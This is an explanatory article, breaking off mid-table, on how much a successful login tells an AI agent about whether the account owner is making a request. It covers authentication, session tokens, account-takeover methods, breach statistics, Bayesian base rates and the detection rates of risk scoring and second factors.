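# How much a successful login tells an AI agent about who is asking

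## What a login proves and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. With access to the right accounts, it can send email, pay an invoice or shut down a cloud server. Users usually give it instructions in a chat window that opens after they log in, and nothing in that window shows who is typing. The agent has the text of the request, the fact that a login succeeded, and perhaps a few details such as the device and the time of day. How much the login should raise its confidence that the right person is asking depends partly on how logins work and partly on how often the wrong people get through them.

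### From the credential to the person

The *account owner* is the person or organisation the provider issued the account to. A *credential* is whatever the system accepts as proof at login, such as a password, a code from a phone, or a passkey (a cryptographic key that a phone or laptop uses to answer a challenge from the site). An *impostor* is someone other than the owner who uses an account without the owner's consent. *Account takeover* occurs when an impostor gains working access to an account.

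A login system checks the credential, and we infer, usually correctly, that the person presenting it is its owner. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this distinction in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues. NIST's *Glossary* defines authentication as the process by which people prove that they possess and control something tied to an account, in order to demonstrate that the account is theirs. The check itself establishes only that control. NIST promises only "reasonable risk-based assurance" that the person logging in today is the same one who used the account before.

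The guideline also grades logins. A password alone gives basic confidence. Two different kinds of proof give high confidence, and the top grade, very high, calls for two kinds of proof including a key that nobody can export from its device or phish from its owner. But in all three grades the confidence is that the visitor controls the credential. Someone else who gains control of it, NIST warns, can often pass as the owner. (NIST's own word for the thing presented is "authenticator"; it keeps "credential" for the record that links that thing to an identity.)

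An impostor here is someone who logs in without the account owner's consent. A bookkeeper who logs in with the director's password is not an impostor if the director shared it. In the arithmetic below, such people are counted with the owner, as are staff who use a company's account on its behalf. NIST also sets wilful sharing aside. Its safeguards are meant for theft, and it concedes that few technical controls can detect an owner who gives a secret away.

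A *session* is the period of access that follows a login, and it can last much longer than the login itself. After verifying the credential, the service generates a random value, the session token, and gives it to the browser, usually as a cookie. The browser sends the token back with every later request, and the service treats whoever sends it as the user who logged in. NIST's *Session Management* requires the token to expire and to be at least 64 bits long, which makes guessing it impractical. The service must also ask the user to authenticate again from time to time, in case they have walked away without logging out. Still, anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it to act as the user. Some newer designs make the browser prove that it holds a secret key without sending the key, so a thief gains less by copying network traffic.

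Agents are often one step further removed from the login. When a user connects a mailbox or a bank to an assistant, the mail provider or bank may give the assistant a separate access token, which lets it act on the user's behalf. That token can stay valid long after the user has left, and NIST forbids services from treating it alone as a sign that the user is present. An impostor who gets into the assistant can therefore also use the accounts connected to it, and may never have to log in to the bank.

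### How impostors get in

Impostors commonly take over accounts in four ways. In phishing, they lure the owner to a fake login page, or phone pretending to be the bank, and collect the password and code the owner gives them. They also exploit reused passwords, using bots to try username and password pairs leaked from one site on thousands of others. Infostealer malware, which typically arrives with an unofficial download, copies saved passwords and session tokens from the owner's computer. Finally, a caller posing as an employee may persuade a company's help desk to reset the password and move the second proof of identity to the caller's phone.

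A thief's login can look ordinary to the service. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support*, a public warning of November 2025, describes frauds in which the thief enters the real password on the bank's real website and then resets it. A one-time code does not prevent this, because the thief asks the owner for the code as well as the password. Phishing kits can now automate the whole process. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, describes kits that relay everything between the victim and the genuine site, including the second factor, and keep the session token that the site sends back. Sellers on Telegram rent out such kits by subscription, in one case for $355 a month.

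A successful login is weaker evidence that the account's owner is asking if the password has leaked, because the owner is no longer the only person who has it. Cloudflare reports that 63% of human logins involve credentials already compromised elsewhere. That figure includes owners using their own leaked passwords, so it doesn't measure how many logins impostors make.

An impostor with a stolen session token can use an account without logging in. This happened to users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in August 2026. According to *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026), the company told affected users that general-purpose malware had collected their sessions along with much else on their machines. Two-factor login did not prevent this, because the site issues the token only after both factors have passed and then treats anyone who replays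 it as already logged in. *Anthropic Warning* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the intruders gained access to paid accounts and used up the victims' usage allowances. Anthropic invalidated the stolen sessions by signing the users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. It also warned them that signing out does not remove the malware, so a user who logged straight back in on the same machine could have the new session stolen too.

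Tokens of this kind circulate in bulk. Okta, a company that sells login systems, searched a collection of infostealer data from 5,871 infected machines that someone released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It found 9,829 distinct Google tokens, 9,213 of them unexpired, and 561 Anthropic tokens, 164 of them unexpired. An unexpired token may still fail if the owner has logged out or the provider has cancelled it, and the counts don't show how many accounts were taken over.

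Attackers who get in through the help desk leave the fewest signs of intrusion in the login record. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an FBI advisory on the criminal group of that name, updated with partner agencies in July 2025, describes how the group does it. The callers first find out which steps a help desk requires for a password reset. They then gather the details they need about one employee from social media, leaked databases and further calls, and ring up as that employee. Once in, they register a second factor of their own, so each later login passes the two-factor check with a device that is on file for the account but belongs to the attacker. NIST calls the replacement of lost credentials "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms", partly because call centres are expensive and the cheaper fallbacks are often less secure.

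An account can also have two users at once. The FBI reports that thieves who talk their way into a bank account nearly always change the password, which locks the owner out. A thief with a copied token doesn't need to change the password, so the owner may keep working in the account without noticing the thief. Two requests made a minute apart may therefore come from different people, so it can be a mistake to ask whether the account as a whole is under its owner's control.

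### The question as a probability

The agent needs to estimate the probability that the person making the request is the owner, given the successful login, its context (the device, place, hour, and session age), and the action requested. Whether that person has a good purpose is a separate question, since an owner may also have bad ones. In one of Cloudflare's cases, a trusted employee used legitimate access to copy client data and then tried to extort the company.

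The arithmetic is simplest in odds. The *odds of an impostor* are the probability that the requester is an impostor divided by the probability that the requester is the owner. They start from a *base rate*, which is the share of successful logins, in some stated group, that impostors make. The group has to be stated because the share need not be the same for, say, dormant consumer mailboxes and the accounts of people who approve payments. Each further piece of evidence then has a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable that evidence is if the requester is an impostor than if the requester is the owner. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them where they were. The rule for combining the two is

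**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

This is Bayes' theorem in a convenient form. Freeman, Jain and colleagues, in *Who Are You?*, a 2016 paper by researchers at LinkedIn and two European universities, applied it to logins. They start where an agent starts, with the credentials already correct, and ask what the remaining information adds. Write *A* for an attack, *L* for a legitimate login, *u* for the account and *x* for the features of the login, such as its network address and browser. Then

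P(A | x, u) / P(L | x, u) = [ p(x, u | A) / p(x, u | L) ] × [ P(A) / P(L) ]

The left-hand side is the odds of an impostor after looking at the features. On the right, the first bracket is the likelihood ratio and the second is the odds beforehand. The formula follows from applying Bayes' theorem separately to the top and bottom of the left-hand side. Both then contain p(x, u), the overall probability of seeing those features on that account, which cancels.

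An example with made-up figures shows how the rule works. Suppose that impostors make 1 in every 1,000 successful logins to a mail service, so the odds of an impostor are 1 to 999. Suppose also that 40% of impostors' logins and 2% of owners' logins come from a country where the account has never been used. For a login from such a country, the likelihood ratio is 40 / 2 = 20, and the new odds are 20 to 999, or roughly 1 to 50. The probability of an impostor has risen from 0.1% to about 2%. Counting logins gives the same answer. Among 100,000 logins, 100 are by impostors and 99,900 by owners; 40 of the impostors' logins and 1,998 of the owners' come from a new country, and 40 out of 2,038 is just under 2%. Although a new country is 20 times as probable when the login is an impostor's, the requester is still very probably the owner, because owners make far more of the logins from new countries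 than impostors do.

A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but the ratio should reflect only what it adds to the first. Someone who logs in from a new country will nearly always have a new network address as well, so an agent that applied a full ratio for each would count the same evidence twice. Freeman and colleagues still treat the features as independent because any exact combination of address and browser is so rare, even among a user's legitimate logins, that they could not estimate its probability directly.

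A base rate for successful logins already accounts for the login having succeeded, so the agent cannot count that success again as reassurance. Cloudflare attributes 94% of all login attempts to bots, but the credential check is meant to filter those attempts, and the base rate describes only the ones that pass. The agent can still adjust its estimate using the context of the login and the content of the request. How low the odds of an impostor must be before the agent acts depends on the harm an impostor could do.

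### Three requests in one session

A firm of a dozen people, for example, has connected an AI assistant to its email and bank account. The firm is the account owner, and anyone it allows to use the assistant counts as the owner here. Somebody is using a logged-in session. The password and the code from the phone were correct when the session began, and the session token is still valid. Three requests arrive, some minutes apart.

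The requester first asks for a summary of the week's mail. This is probably the most ordinary request such an assistant gets, but a small firm's mail contains its invoices, its customers' details and the names of the people who approve payments.

The next request is to change the email account's recovery address, where the provider sends a reset link when a user forgets the password. People change it when they leave an old provider or when a colleague departs. But whoever reads the mail at the new address may be able to take the account back later, even after the firm changes the password.

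Last, the requester asks the assistant to send €50,000 to a payee the firm has never paid. That is close to the median request of $48,950 among the attempts at payment fraud by email that Cloudflare's analysts identified in 2025. The analysts suspect that fraudsters choose amounts large enough to be worth the trouble but small enough to avoid needing a senior manager's approval. But €50,000 is also about what a delivery van costs, and a firm buying one may well be dealing with the seller for the first time.

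## How often a successful login is an impostor's

An assistant facing those three requests needs a base rate for how often a successful login is an impostor's. The figures people usually quote about stolen credentials come from annual data breach reports, which describe how intruders got into organisations that suffered a breach. Using those figures to estimate the base rate requires several more numbers.

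### What the breach reports count

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes one of the best-known reports on data breaches. It pools records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, and counts an incident as a breach only when data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. It sorts breaches by *initial access vector*, the way the intruder first got in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers November 2024 to October 2025. Software flaws were the most common vector in that period, at 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, behind phishing at 16%. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the report's 19 years that stolen credentials were not the most common vector.

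These percentages exclude breaches that staff caused by mistake, for instance by sending a file to the wrong person, and those in which insiders misused access they already had. That leaves about 20,000 of the roughly 22,000 breaches in Verizon's data.

Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in how breaches are counted. The 2026 edition added a vector called pretexting, in which the intruder manipulates the victim with an invented story in a live exchange, often by phone. A typical case is a caller who poses as an employee to get a password reset. Many of these breaches also involve credential abuse, so some that would have been counted there now fall under pretexting, which accounts for 6% of breaches. Verizon says credential abuse would have been 16% without the new category, so the change explains three of the nine points of the fall.

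The number of breaches in Verizon's records that began with stolen credentials rose by about a fifth between the two editions, even though their share fell by two fifths. The previous edition's 22% applied to 9,891 breaches, which makes about 2,200, and the new 13% applies to 19,905, which makes about 2,600. Verizon's collection had doubled in size, partly because it now gathers data in bulk on public extortion campaigns and ransomware gangs, so neither change shows whether accounts became safer.

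The vector also covers only the first step of a breach. Verizon finds credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, a higher share than for software flaws. The later steps matter just as much for an agent, because an intruder who enters through a flaw in a file server and then logs in with an employee's password is an impostor in that employee's account. Even the first step can be uncertain, since Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) says that investigators sometimes cannot trace a stolen password to its source, which may have been an earlier phishing attack that nobody noticed.

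The share of breaches attributed to stolen credentials depends heavily on the definition used. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) found that stolen credentials were used in 24% of all breaches, a total that included many staff errors. With errors and insider misuse excluded, stolen credentials were the initial access vector in 38% of breaches for the same year. The 2025 edition counted each breach under only one vector and restated the 38% as 31%. Comparing the original 38% with this year's 13% therefore mixes a change in method with a change over time.

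Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports an even lower figure. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations in 2025. Among the cases in which Mandiant could identify how the intruder got in, 9% started with stolen credentials, down from 16% in 2024. The most common starting point was software flaws (32%), followed by voice phishing (11%) and footholds that a different intruder had already established (10%). Email phishing has dropped to 6%.

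Its category of stolen credentials covers passwords from infostealers, leaked databases and criminal forums, but not passwords that a caller persuades an employee to reveal, which count as voice phishing. The category also typically includes cases where the first trace of the intruder is a login with valid credentials, however the intruder got them.

Figures from Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, seem to contradict both. The company's *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) attributes 65% of initial access to "identity-based techniques" and only 22% to software flaws. Its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) says that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of investigations. That figure includes weaknesses an intruder used after getting in, so it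 is closer in kind to Verizon's 39% than to Verizon's 13%.

The table sets the main figures side by side. Its fourth row, from SecurityWeek (2026), gives Mandiant's results for break-ins to cloud services alone.

| Source | Stolen credentials | Software flaws | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2025 edition | 22% | 20% | Breaches other than staff errors and insider misuse |
| Verizon, 2026 edition | 13% | 31% | The same, with pretexting as a separate vector |
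| Mandiant, all cases | 9% | 32% | Its 2025 investigations with a known way in |
| SecurityWeek, on Mandiant's cloud cases | 16% | 6% | Its investigations of cloud break-ins |
| Palo Alto Networks | 65%, including social engineering | 22% | Initial access in Unit 42's cases |

Different definitions explain part of the gap between 9% and 65%. Unit 42's category includes social engineering, which covers phishing and pretexting. Adding both kinds of phishing to Mandiant's stolen credentials gives 26%, and adding phishing and pretexting to Verizon's credential abuse gives 35%. Differences in the cases each report covers probably explain much of the remaining gap, which is at least 30 points. In Mandiant's cloud cases, the same sum (voice phishing 23%, stolen credentials 16%, email phishing 15%) is 54%, about double its figure for all cases and closer to Unit 42's 65%. Both Mandiant sums use the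 same definitions, but cloud services offer an intruder fewer unpatched servers to attack and more login pages.

An assistant that works in mailboxes and bank accounts resembles the cloud cases more than the others. Third-party compromise made up 17% of the cloud cases. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes how attackers break into a software vendor, take the long-lived tokens and keys it holds for its customers, and use those to get into the customers' systems. In such a case, the account's owner has made no mistake and has no infected computer.

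Industry breach figures also don't show where a login is more likely to be an impostor's. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), credential abuse started 15% of breaches in finance, 11% in healthcare and manufacturing, and 8% in education. Each figure is a share of the industry's breaches, so it falls when other kinds of breach are more common. Software flaws started 34% of breaches in education and 22% in finance. Education could therefore have more credential breaches per login than finance and still show the lower percentage.

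### From breaches to logins

A breach report gives the share of breaches that started with a stolen credential, or P(stolen credential | breach). An agent that sees a successful login needs the probability that an impostor made it, or P(impostor | successful login). Mistaking the first for the second is a familiar error with conditional probabilities. If drunk drivers caused a third of a country's fatal crashes, it wouldn't follow that a third of its drivers were drunk.

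A made-up firm with 1,000 employees illustrates the size of the error. Each employee logs in four times a day on 250 working days, which makes a million successful logins a year. The firm has one breach that year, which began with a stolen password. In a breach report on this firm, stolen credentials would account for 100% of breaches.

The impostor's share of logins depends on how often the intruder logged in. Mandiant's median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days in 2025. If the intruder logged in five times a day for 14 days, 70 of a million successful logins were an impostor's, or about 1 in 14,000 (0.007%), in a year when every breach at the firm came through a stolen password.

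The general formula has four parts:

**base rate = breaches per year × share of breaches with impostor logins × impostor logins per breach ÷ successful logins per year**

The breach reports supply only the second part. Suppose the same firm is breached once every ten years on average. With Verizon's 13% as the share, the base rate is 0.1 × 0.13 × 70 / 1,000,000, or 0.9 per million logins. Verizon's 39%, which includes the later stages of a breach, gives 2.7 per million, and Unit 42's 65% gives 4.6. The base rate therefore varies by a factor of five depending on which share is used, which is the dispute over whether criminals "break in" or "log in". It varies by a factor of ten depending on whether the firm is breached every year or every ten years, and the breach reports don't include how often a firm is breached.

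Verizon's breach data couldn't easily show how often a successful login is an impostor's. In an appendix to the company's 2026 report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers against treating its percentages as probabilities. Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, but that doesn't mean any company has a 48% chance of an attack. The data include an attack only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, and a usable record reached one of Verizon's contributors. Verizon describes the collection as a "sample of convenience". It also leaves out incidents that affect only private individuals, such as the takeover of somebody's personal mailbox.

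The formula gives only an average over the whole year. The intruder's 70 logins in the example all fall within two weeks and, if the intruder had a single password, on one account. The employee who owns that account logged in about 40 times in the same two weeks. The intruder therefore made 70 of the account's roughly 110 logins in that period, or about 64%, and none of the logins on the firm's other 999 accounts. An agent needs the average because it doesn't know whether it is dealing with that account during those two weeks.

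### Takeovers per login and per account

Measuring a base rate directly requires counts of successful logins and takeovers from the same service, but large sets of real login data are seldom made public. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) reports both counts for Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company that gave researchers access to its data. The data covers 3.3 million customers who used one login for services such as cloud storage and phone bills between February 2020 and February 2021. Of 31.3 million login attempts, 12.5 million succeeded, and Telenor's security team identified 87 of those as account takeovers.

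That is 7 per million successful logins, or 1 in about 144,000. (Dividing by all attempts would give 2.8 per million, but failed attempts never reach an agent.) Chance alone could have moved the result to anywhere between about 5.6 and 8.6 per million.

The larger uncertainty is how many takeovers Telenor missed. Its team could count only those that it or somebody else noticed. An owner notices when a thief changes the password, but may not notice when a thief only looks through stored photographs. So the 7 per million is best treated as a minimum for that service in that year. It may also be low compared with other services, because many customers could log in without a password by letting Telenor's mobile network verify their phone number, which a thief who has only a leaked password can't do.

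*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (2014), by Elie Bursztein and colleagues at Google, gives an older figure in a different unit. It reports an average of 9 manual hijackings per million active users per day in 2012 and 2013. In a manual hijacking, a person rather than a bot breaks into an account and works through it by hand. Over a year, that rate comes to 9 × 365 = 3,285 per million, or about 0.33% of accounts (1 in 300), if no account is hijacked twice. The count excludes hijackings by bots and any manual ones that Google failed to recognise.

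Telenor's figure of 7 per million is per login, while Google's 9 per million is per account per day. Per million accounts per year, Telenor had 26 takeovers (87 among 3.3 million customers) and Google had 3,285, about 125 times as many. A mailbox is worth more to a thief than a phone bill because it receives password resets for other accounts. Google also serves the whole world, while Telenor's service had customers in one country. The two companies used different methods to find takeovers, seven years apart. The published figures don't show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

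To convert Google's rate into a rate per login, we have to assume how often people log in. For simplicity, we also assume that each hijacker logs in once. If owners log in four times a year, which is about the average at Telenor, impostors make roughly 820 of every million successful logins, or 1 in 1,200. If owners log in weekly, the figure falls to 63 per million, and if they log in daily, it falls to 9. The impostors' share falls because owners log in more often while the number of hijackings stays the same.

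A low rate of impostors per login can reflect short sessions rather than safe accounts. A bank that signs customers out after ten minutes gets many more logins from owners than a mail service that keeps people signed in for months. If thieves take over the same number of accounts at both, a login to the mail service is more likely to be an impostor's. The rate also excludes thieves who use a copied session token, because they never log in.

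For an agent that works inside long sessions, the share of accounts with an impostor in them at a given moment may be more useful than the share of logins made by impostors. This equals the rate of new takeovers multiplied by how long each one lasts on average. At Google's rate, if hijackers kept an account for an average of three days (an invented figure), 27 accounts in every million would have a hijacker inside at any time. If they kept it for a month, 270 would.

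Averages also hide large differences between groups of users. Bursztein and colleagues found that people in a hijacking victim's address book were 36 times as likely to be hijacked as other users, which makes sense because hijackers use the mailbox to write to the victim's contacts. Thirty-six times Google's average is about 324 per million per day. If the risk stayed that high for a month, about 1% of those contacts would be hijacked. For the firm with the assistant, learning that a thief took over a supplier's mailbox last week would therefore matter more than most of the figures in this section.

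Both measurements predate the surge in voice phishing that Mandiant describes. Newer official figures tend to count complaints and losses. In a November 2025 warning about bank impersonators, the FBI reported more than 5,100 complaints of account takeover since January, with losses above $262 million, or about $51,000 per complaint. That average helps in judging how much harm a takeover can do. The complaints can't be converted into a rate, because the FBI gave no count of accounts or logins and many victims never complain to it.

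Leak statistics are also recent and more relevant, but they don't measure how many successful logins are an impostor's. Descope (2026), a company that sells login software, takes several from Verizon's latest data. Small organisations had a median of seven credential leaks over the year, and large ones about 20. Among ransomware victims, 73% had a leak or an infostealer infection within the year. Not every leak leads to a takeover, because some of the passwords are out of date, a second factor protects others, and criminals don't try them all.

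### Two figures that mislead

In October 2011, a graphic on Facebook's security blog stated that only 0.06% of the site's more than one billion logins a day were compromised. That figure looks like a base rate. Journalists multiplied the two numbers and reported that hackers were getting into 600,000 Facebook accounts every day.

Facebook then explained that the figure counted logins it had blocked because it wasn't sure the owner was behind them. That makes it nearly useless for an agent, which meets only the impostors that the login system let through. Some of the blocked logins must have been the owners' own, made from a hotel or a new phone, say, and the count leaves out impostors Facebook didn't suspect. Better detection would have raised the published percentage while lowering the true share of successful logins that were impostors'. Taken at face value, 0.06% is 600 per million, about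 86 times Telenor's rate.

Treating Cloudflare's figures on leaked passwords as rates of impostor logins leads to a larger error. Before it reported that 63% of human logins involved compromised credentials, the company reported that 41% of successful logins to the sites it protects between September and November 2024 used leaked passwords. Most of those logins, too, were probably the owners' own, although the word "successful" makes the figure sound even more like a measure of impostors. If even one in a hundred of the logins with leaked passwords came from an impostor, impostors would account for 0.4% of all successful logins, nearly 600 times the rate that Telenor detected.

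The odds rule from the previous section limits how much an agent can learn from a leaked password. If 63% of owners use one, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6, which it reaches when every impostor uses one too. A leaked password therefore raises the odds of an impostor only a little, because so many owners also use one.

The limit is different where leaked passwords are rare. Descope reports that in the median organisation Verizon examined, about 4% of users had a password that appears in breach data. The ratio there could be as high as 1 / 0.04 = 25. It would be lower in practice, since impostors who phish a password or copy a session token don't need one that has already leaked. Still, a leaked password is stronger evidence of an impostor on such a company account than on an ordinary shopping site, even though the shopping site's headline number is much more alarming.

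### The group and the starting odds

The firm in the example belongs to several groups, each with its own base rate. It is a small business, a user of a particular mail provider, the owner of an account that can pay invoices, and perhaps a contact of someone whose mailbox a thief hijacked last week.

A narrow group fits the case better, but there is less data about it. Telenor found one takeover for every 38,000 customers in a year. In a group much smaller than 38,000, the most likely count for a year is zero, but that doesn't mean the rate is zero. The sensible choice is the narrowest group with enough takeovers to estimate a rate. If a fact such as an unfamiliar device defines the group, the group's rate already accounts for it, so it can't raise the odds again.

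No measured rate fits a dozen people who have connected an AI assistant to their email and bank account, so the running example assumes that **impostors make 1 in every 10,000 successful logins**. The odds of an impostor are then 1 to 9,999 before the agent looks at the context or the request. This rate replaces the 1 in 1,000 used earlier only to show how the rule works.

The assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 is deliberately about 14 times Telenor's, to allow for undetected takeovers and for accounts that are more attractive to thieves. If that rate had been true at Telenor, there would have been 1,250 impostor logins in the year, of which the security team found 7%. That is pessimistic but not absurd. Google's rate also works out to 1 in 10,000 if owners log in about 33 times a year and each hijacker logs in once.

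The assumption also gives a believable result for the firm. Twelve people who log in twice each working day make 6,000 logins a year, which implies an average of 0.6 impostor logins a year. These come in clusters, so if an impostor typically logs in ten times before somebody notices, the firm would have one takeover in about 17 years. A firm whose staff stay signed in for weeks would have far fewer logins, so for the same risk of takeover, a larger share of its logins would be impostors'.

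The true figure for a given service could easily be ten times higher or lower. Because the rule multiplies, anyone with a better number can scale the odds in the following sections in proportion. Starting from 1 in 1,000 makes them about ten times higher, and starting from Telenor's detected rate makes them about 14 times lower.

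## How strongly a login points to the owner

The assumed rate of 1 impostor in 10,000 successful logins is an average. An agent may know more about the current session, such as what proof the login required, whether the device was familiar and how long ago the login happened. Each detail can raise or lower the odds of an impostor, by an amount that depends on how easily an impostor could have produced the same detail.

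### Guessers and thieves

Suppose an owner gets into the account on 95% of attempts, and a stranger guessing passwords gets in on 1 attempt in 10,000. The owner's attempt is then 0.95 / 0.0001 = 9,500 times as likely to succeed as the stranger's, so a successful login is very strong evidence that it came from the owner. Both figures are assumptions, but the first is close to a measured one. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) found that 95.8% of Google's users got in when the site asked only for a password.

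The same login does very little to rule out a thief who already has the password. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, a Google study of manual hijacking by Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, sampled 300 network addresses a day that hijackers were using in autumn 2012. The hijackers had the correct password 75% of the time, counting retries with trivial variants. If every correct password led to a login, success would favour the owner by only 0.95 / 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1. The likelihood ratio for a thief over the owner would be 0.79, which hardly moves the odds. A login favours the owner a little more on sites that, like Google, stop some thieves who have the right password.

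A password check also changes which impostors are left. Suppose guessers make a million attempts on a site and thieves with stolen passwords make 1,000. At the rates above, the guessers get in 100 times and the thieves 750 times. An agent deals only with people who got in, so an impostor it encounters is usually a thief.

The base rate already includes this filtering. Applying the thief's ratio on top of it would cause little error, lowering the rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12,700. Applying the guesser's ratio would lower it to 1 in 95 million, and the agent would treat a rare but real danger as impossible.

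Owners seldom have time to change a stolen password before a hijacker tries it. Google's researchers entered 200 decoy credentials into phishing pages, and hijackers tried to log in to 20% of those accounts within 30 minutes and 50% within seven hours.

### Scoring the context

A correct password does little to rule out a thief, so many sites also use *risk-based authentication*, which means scoring a login by its context, such as the device and location, and asking for more proof when the score is high. The LinkedIn model that supplied the odds formula in the first section is the best-documented example.

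For each login with correct credentials, the model computes the likelihood ratio of the login's features and compares it with a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule catches more attacks while flagging the same share of owners, if the probabilities are exactly right.

They never are, because a site has few confirmed attacks to learn from. Besides treating the features as independent, Freeman and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker's network address and browser have nothing to do with whose account it is. With *x₁* for the address and *x₂* for the browser, the score becomes

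score = [ P(A | x₁) × p(x₁) / p(x₁ | u, L) ] × [ P(A | x₂) × p(x₂) / p(x₂ | u, L) ] × [ p(u | A) / p(u | L) ]

Here P(A | x₁) is the probability that a login from that address is an attack, which the site estimates from lists of addresses with a record of abuse. The term p(x₁) is the address's share of all logins to the site, and p(x₁ | u, L) is its share of this user's own legitimate logins. The second bracket does the same for the browser. The last bracket accounts for attackers preferring some accounts and some owners logging in more often than others. The formula leaves out the overall probability of an attack, which is the same for every login and only shifts the threshold.

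A browser that is common on the site but rare for this user raises the score. If a browser accounts for 20% of the site's logins but only 1% of this user's, it multiplies the score by 20, assuming attackers use it no more than anyone else. If it accounted for 90% of the user's logins instead, it would multiply the score by 0.22.

A browser or address the owner has never used would make the formula divide by zero. The model avoids this by reserving a little probability for unseen values, with more for values that resemble the owner's history. A new address from the owner's usual internet provider therefore looks less suspicious than one from a new country.

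Freeman and colleagues also describe a version with two thresholds. The site lets the user in if the score is below the lower threshold and refuses if it is above the upper one. If the score is between them, the site asks for further proof, such as a code sent to the registered phone. This gives an owner on a new laptop a way to log in, while making it harder for a thief who has only the password.

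To test the model, the researchers built login histories from the last six months of 2014 and scored logins from the first half of 2015, including about 300,000 legitimate ones. They set the threshold so that the model flagged 10% of owners' logins. At that threshold, it caught 44% of labelled takeover attempts using the IP address alone, 47% using the browser alone, and 75% using both. Letting the model learn how much weight to give each feature raised that to 89%.

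Most agents should expect a detection rate below 89%, because that figure combines two kinds of attempt. The model caught 95% of the attempts from a single botnet attack, but LinkedIn's existing defences had already blocked nearly all of those. An agent would encounter the other kind, accounts that impostors had taken over, and the model caught 77% of them.

Both assumptions can fail. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that address and browser are related, since phone browsers tend to appear on phone networks, but they found that each still added information to the other. The assumption about attackers is weaker, because a phishing page can record the victim's browser and location along with the password. When they simulated a phisher who copied the victim's browser and used an address in the victim's country, the model still caught 74% of attempts. Without the lists of abusive addresses,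 it caught 19%, compared with 10% for flagging logins at random. A careful phisher whose address was not on those lists would therefore look much like the owner. According to *Anatomy of Account Takeover*, a talk by the Google engineer Milka (2018), attackers had by then begun to collect the data that such scores depend on.

### Most flagged logins are the owner's

At the rate Telenor detected, 7 impostors per million successful logins, an alarm that catches 89% of takeovers and flags 10% of owners would nearly always be flagging an owner. Out of a million logins, it would flag 6.2 of the 7 impostors and about 100,000 owners, which is **one impostor in every 16,000 flagged logins**. With the 77% figure, it would be one in about 18,500.

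The flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.89 / 0.10 = 8.9, so it multiplies the odds of an impostor by about nine. If those odds were very small before the flag, they are still small after it. A login that isn't flagged has a ratio of 0.11 / 0.90, or 0.12, which divides the odds by about eight.

In 2000, Axelsson applied this argument to software that searches a network's activity logs for intruders, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intruder. Even if the software recognised all 20, a false alarm on 1 innocent record in 1,000 would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were real. For two-thirds of them to be real, it could raise a false alarm on no more than about 1 innocent record in 100,000.

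The share of alarms that are real depends far more on how often the software flags innocent people than on how many intruders it detects. In Axelsson's example, recognising 70% of intruders' records instead of all of them lowers that share only from 66% to 58%. For half the flagged logins at Telenor to be impostors', the alarm could flag only about 6 owners per million, while LinkedIn's threshold flagged 100,000 per million. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a system that was so often wrong, and users who face constant identity checks from an assistant might start ignoring those too.

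Wiefling and colleagues replayed Telenor's 87 confirmed account takeovers through the LinkedIn model, which detected 68 of them (78%). At that setting, an owner with 12 earlier logins had to give further proof about every sixth time, which seems tolerable. Raising detection to 83% meant checking the same owner at more than half of logins, and raising it to 90% meant checking every time.

A flag at the tolerable setting has a likelihood ratio of about 4.7, which is the detection rate of 0.78 divided by the false-alarm rate of one-sixth. With only 87 cases, the true detection rate could be from about 68% to 86%. The rate may also be lower for takeovers that Telenor never noticed, because an impostor who resembles the owner is harder to spot both at the time and in a replay.

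The model flagged owners more often if they logged in rarely. When the threshold was set to stop 99% of simulated attackers who imitated a local user, daily users had to give further proof at about one login in four, while people who logged in weekly or less often had to do so almost every time. Browsers update and network addresses change between visits, so an unfamiliar device is weaker evidence of an attacker on an account its owner opens monthly than on one they use daily.

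### Codes, prompts and keys

Asking for a second proof separates owners from thieves better than scoring the context does. Doerfler and colleagues measured this at Google in 2018, using more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts. The table below combines their results with those of *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study of 7,861 business accounts that had a second proof switched on and where attackers had tried a leaked password. The column for owners covers Google users who had turned on two-factor login and were on a familiar device or network.

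| Second proof | Owners who passed | Bulk phishers who passed | Targeted attackers who passed | Attackers with a leaked password who passed (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 82% | 4% | 24% | 1.66% |
| Code from an app | 75% | 6% | No figure | 0.99% |
| Prompt on the phone | 76% | 1% | 10% | 0.97% |
| Security key | 67% | None, in a very small sample | None, in two attacks | No figure |

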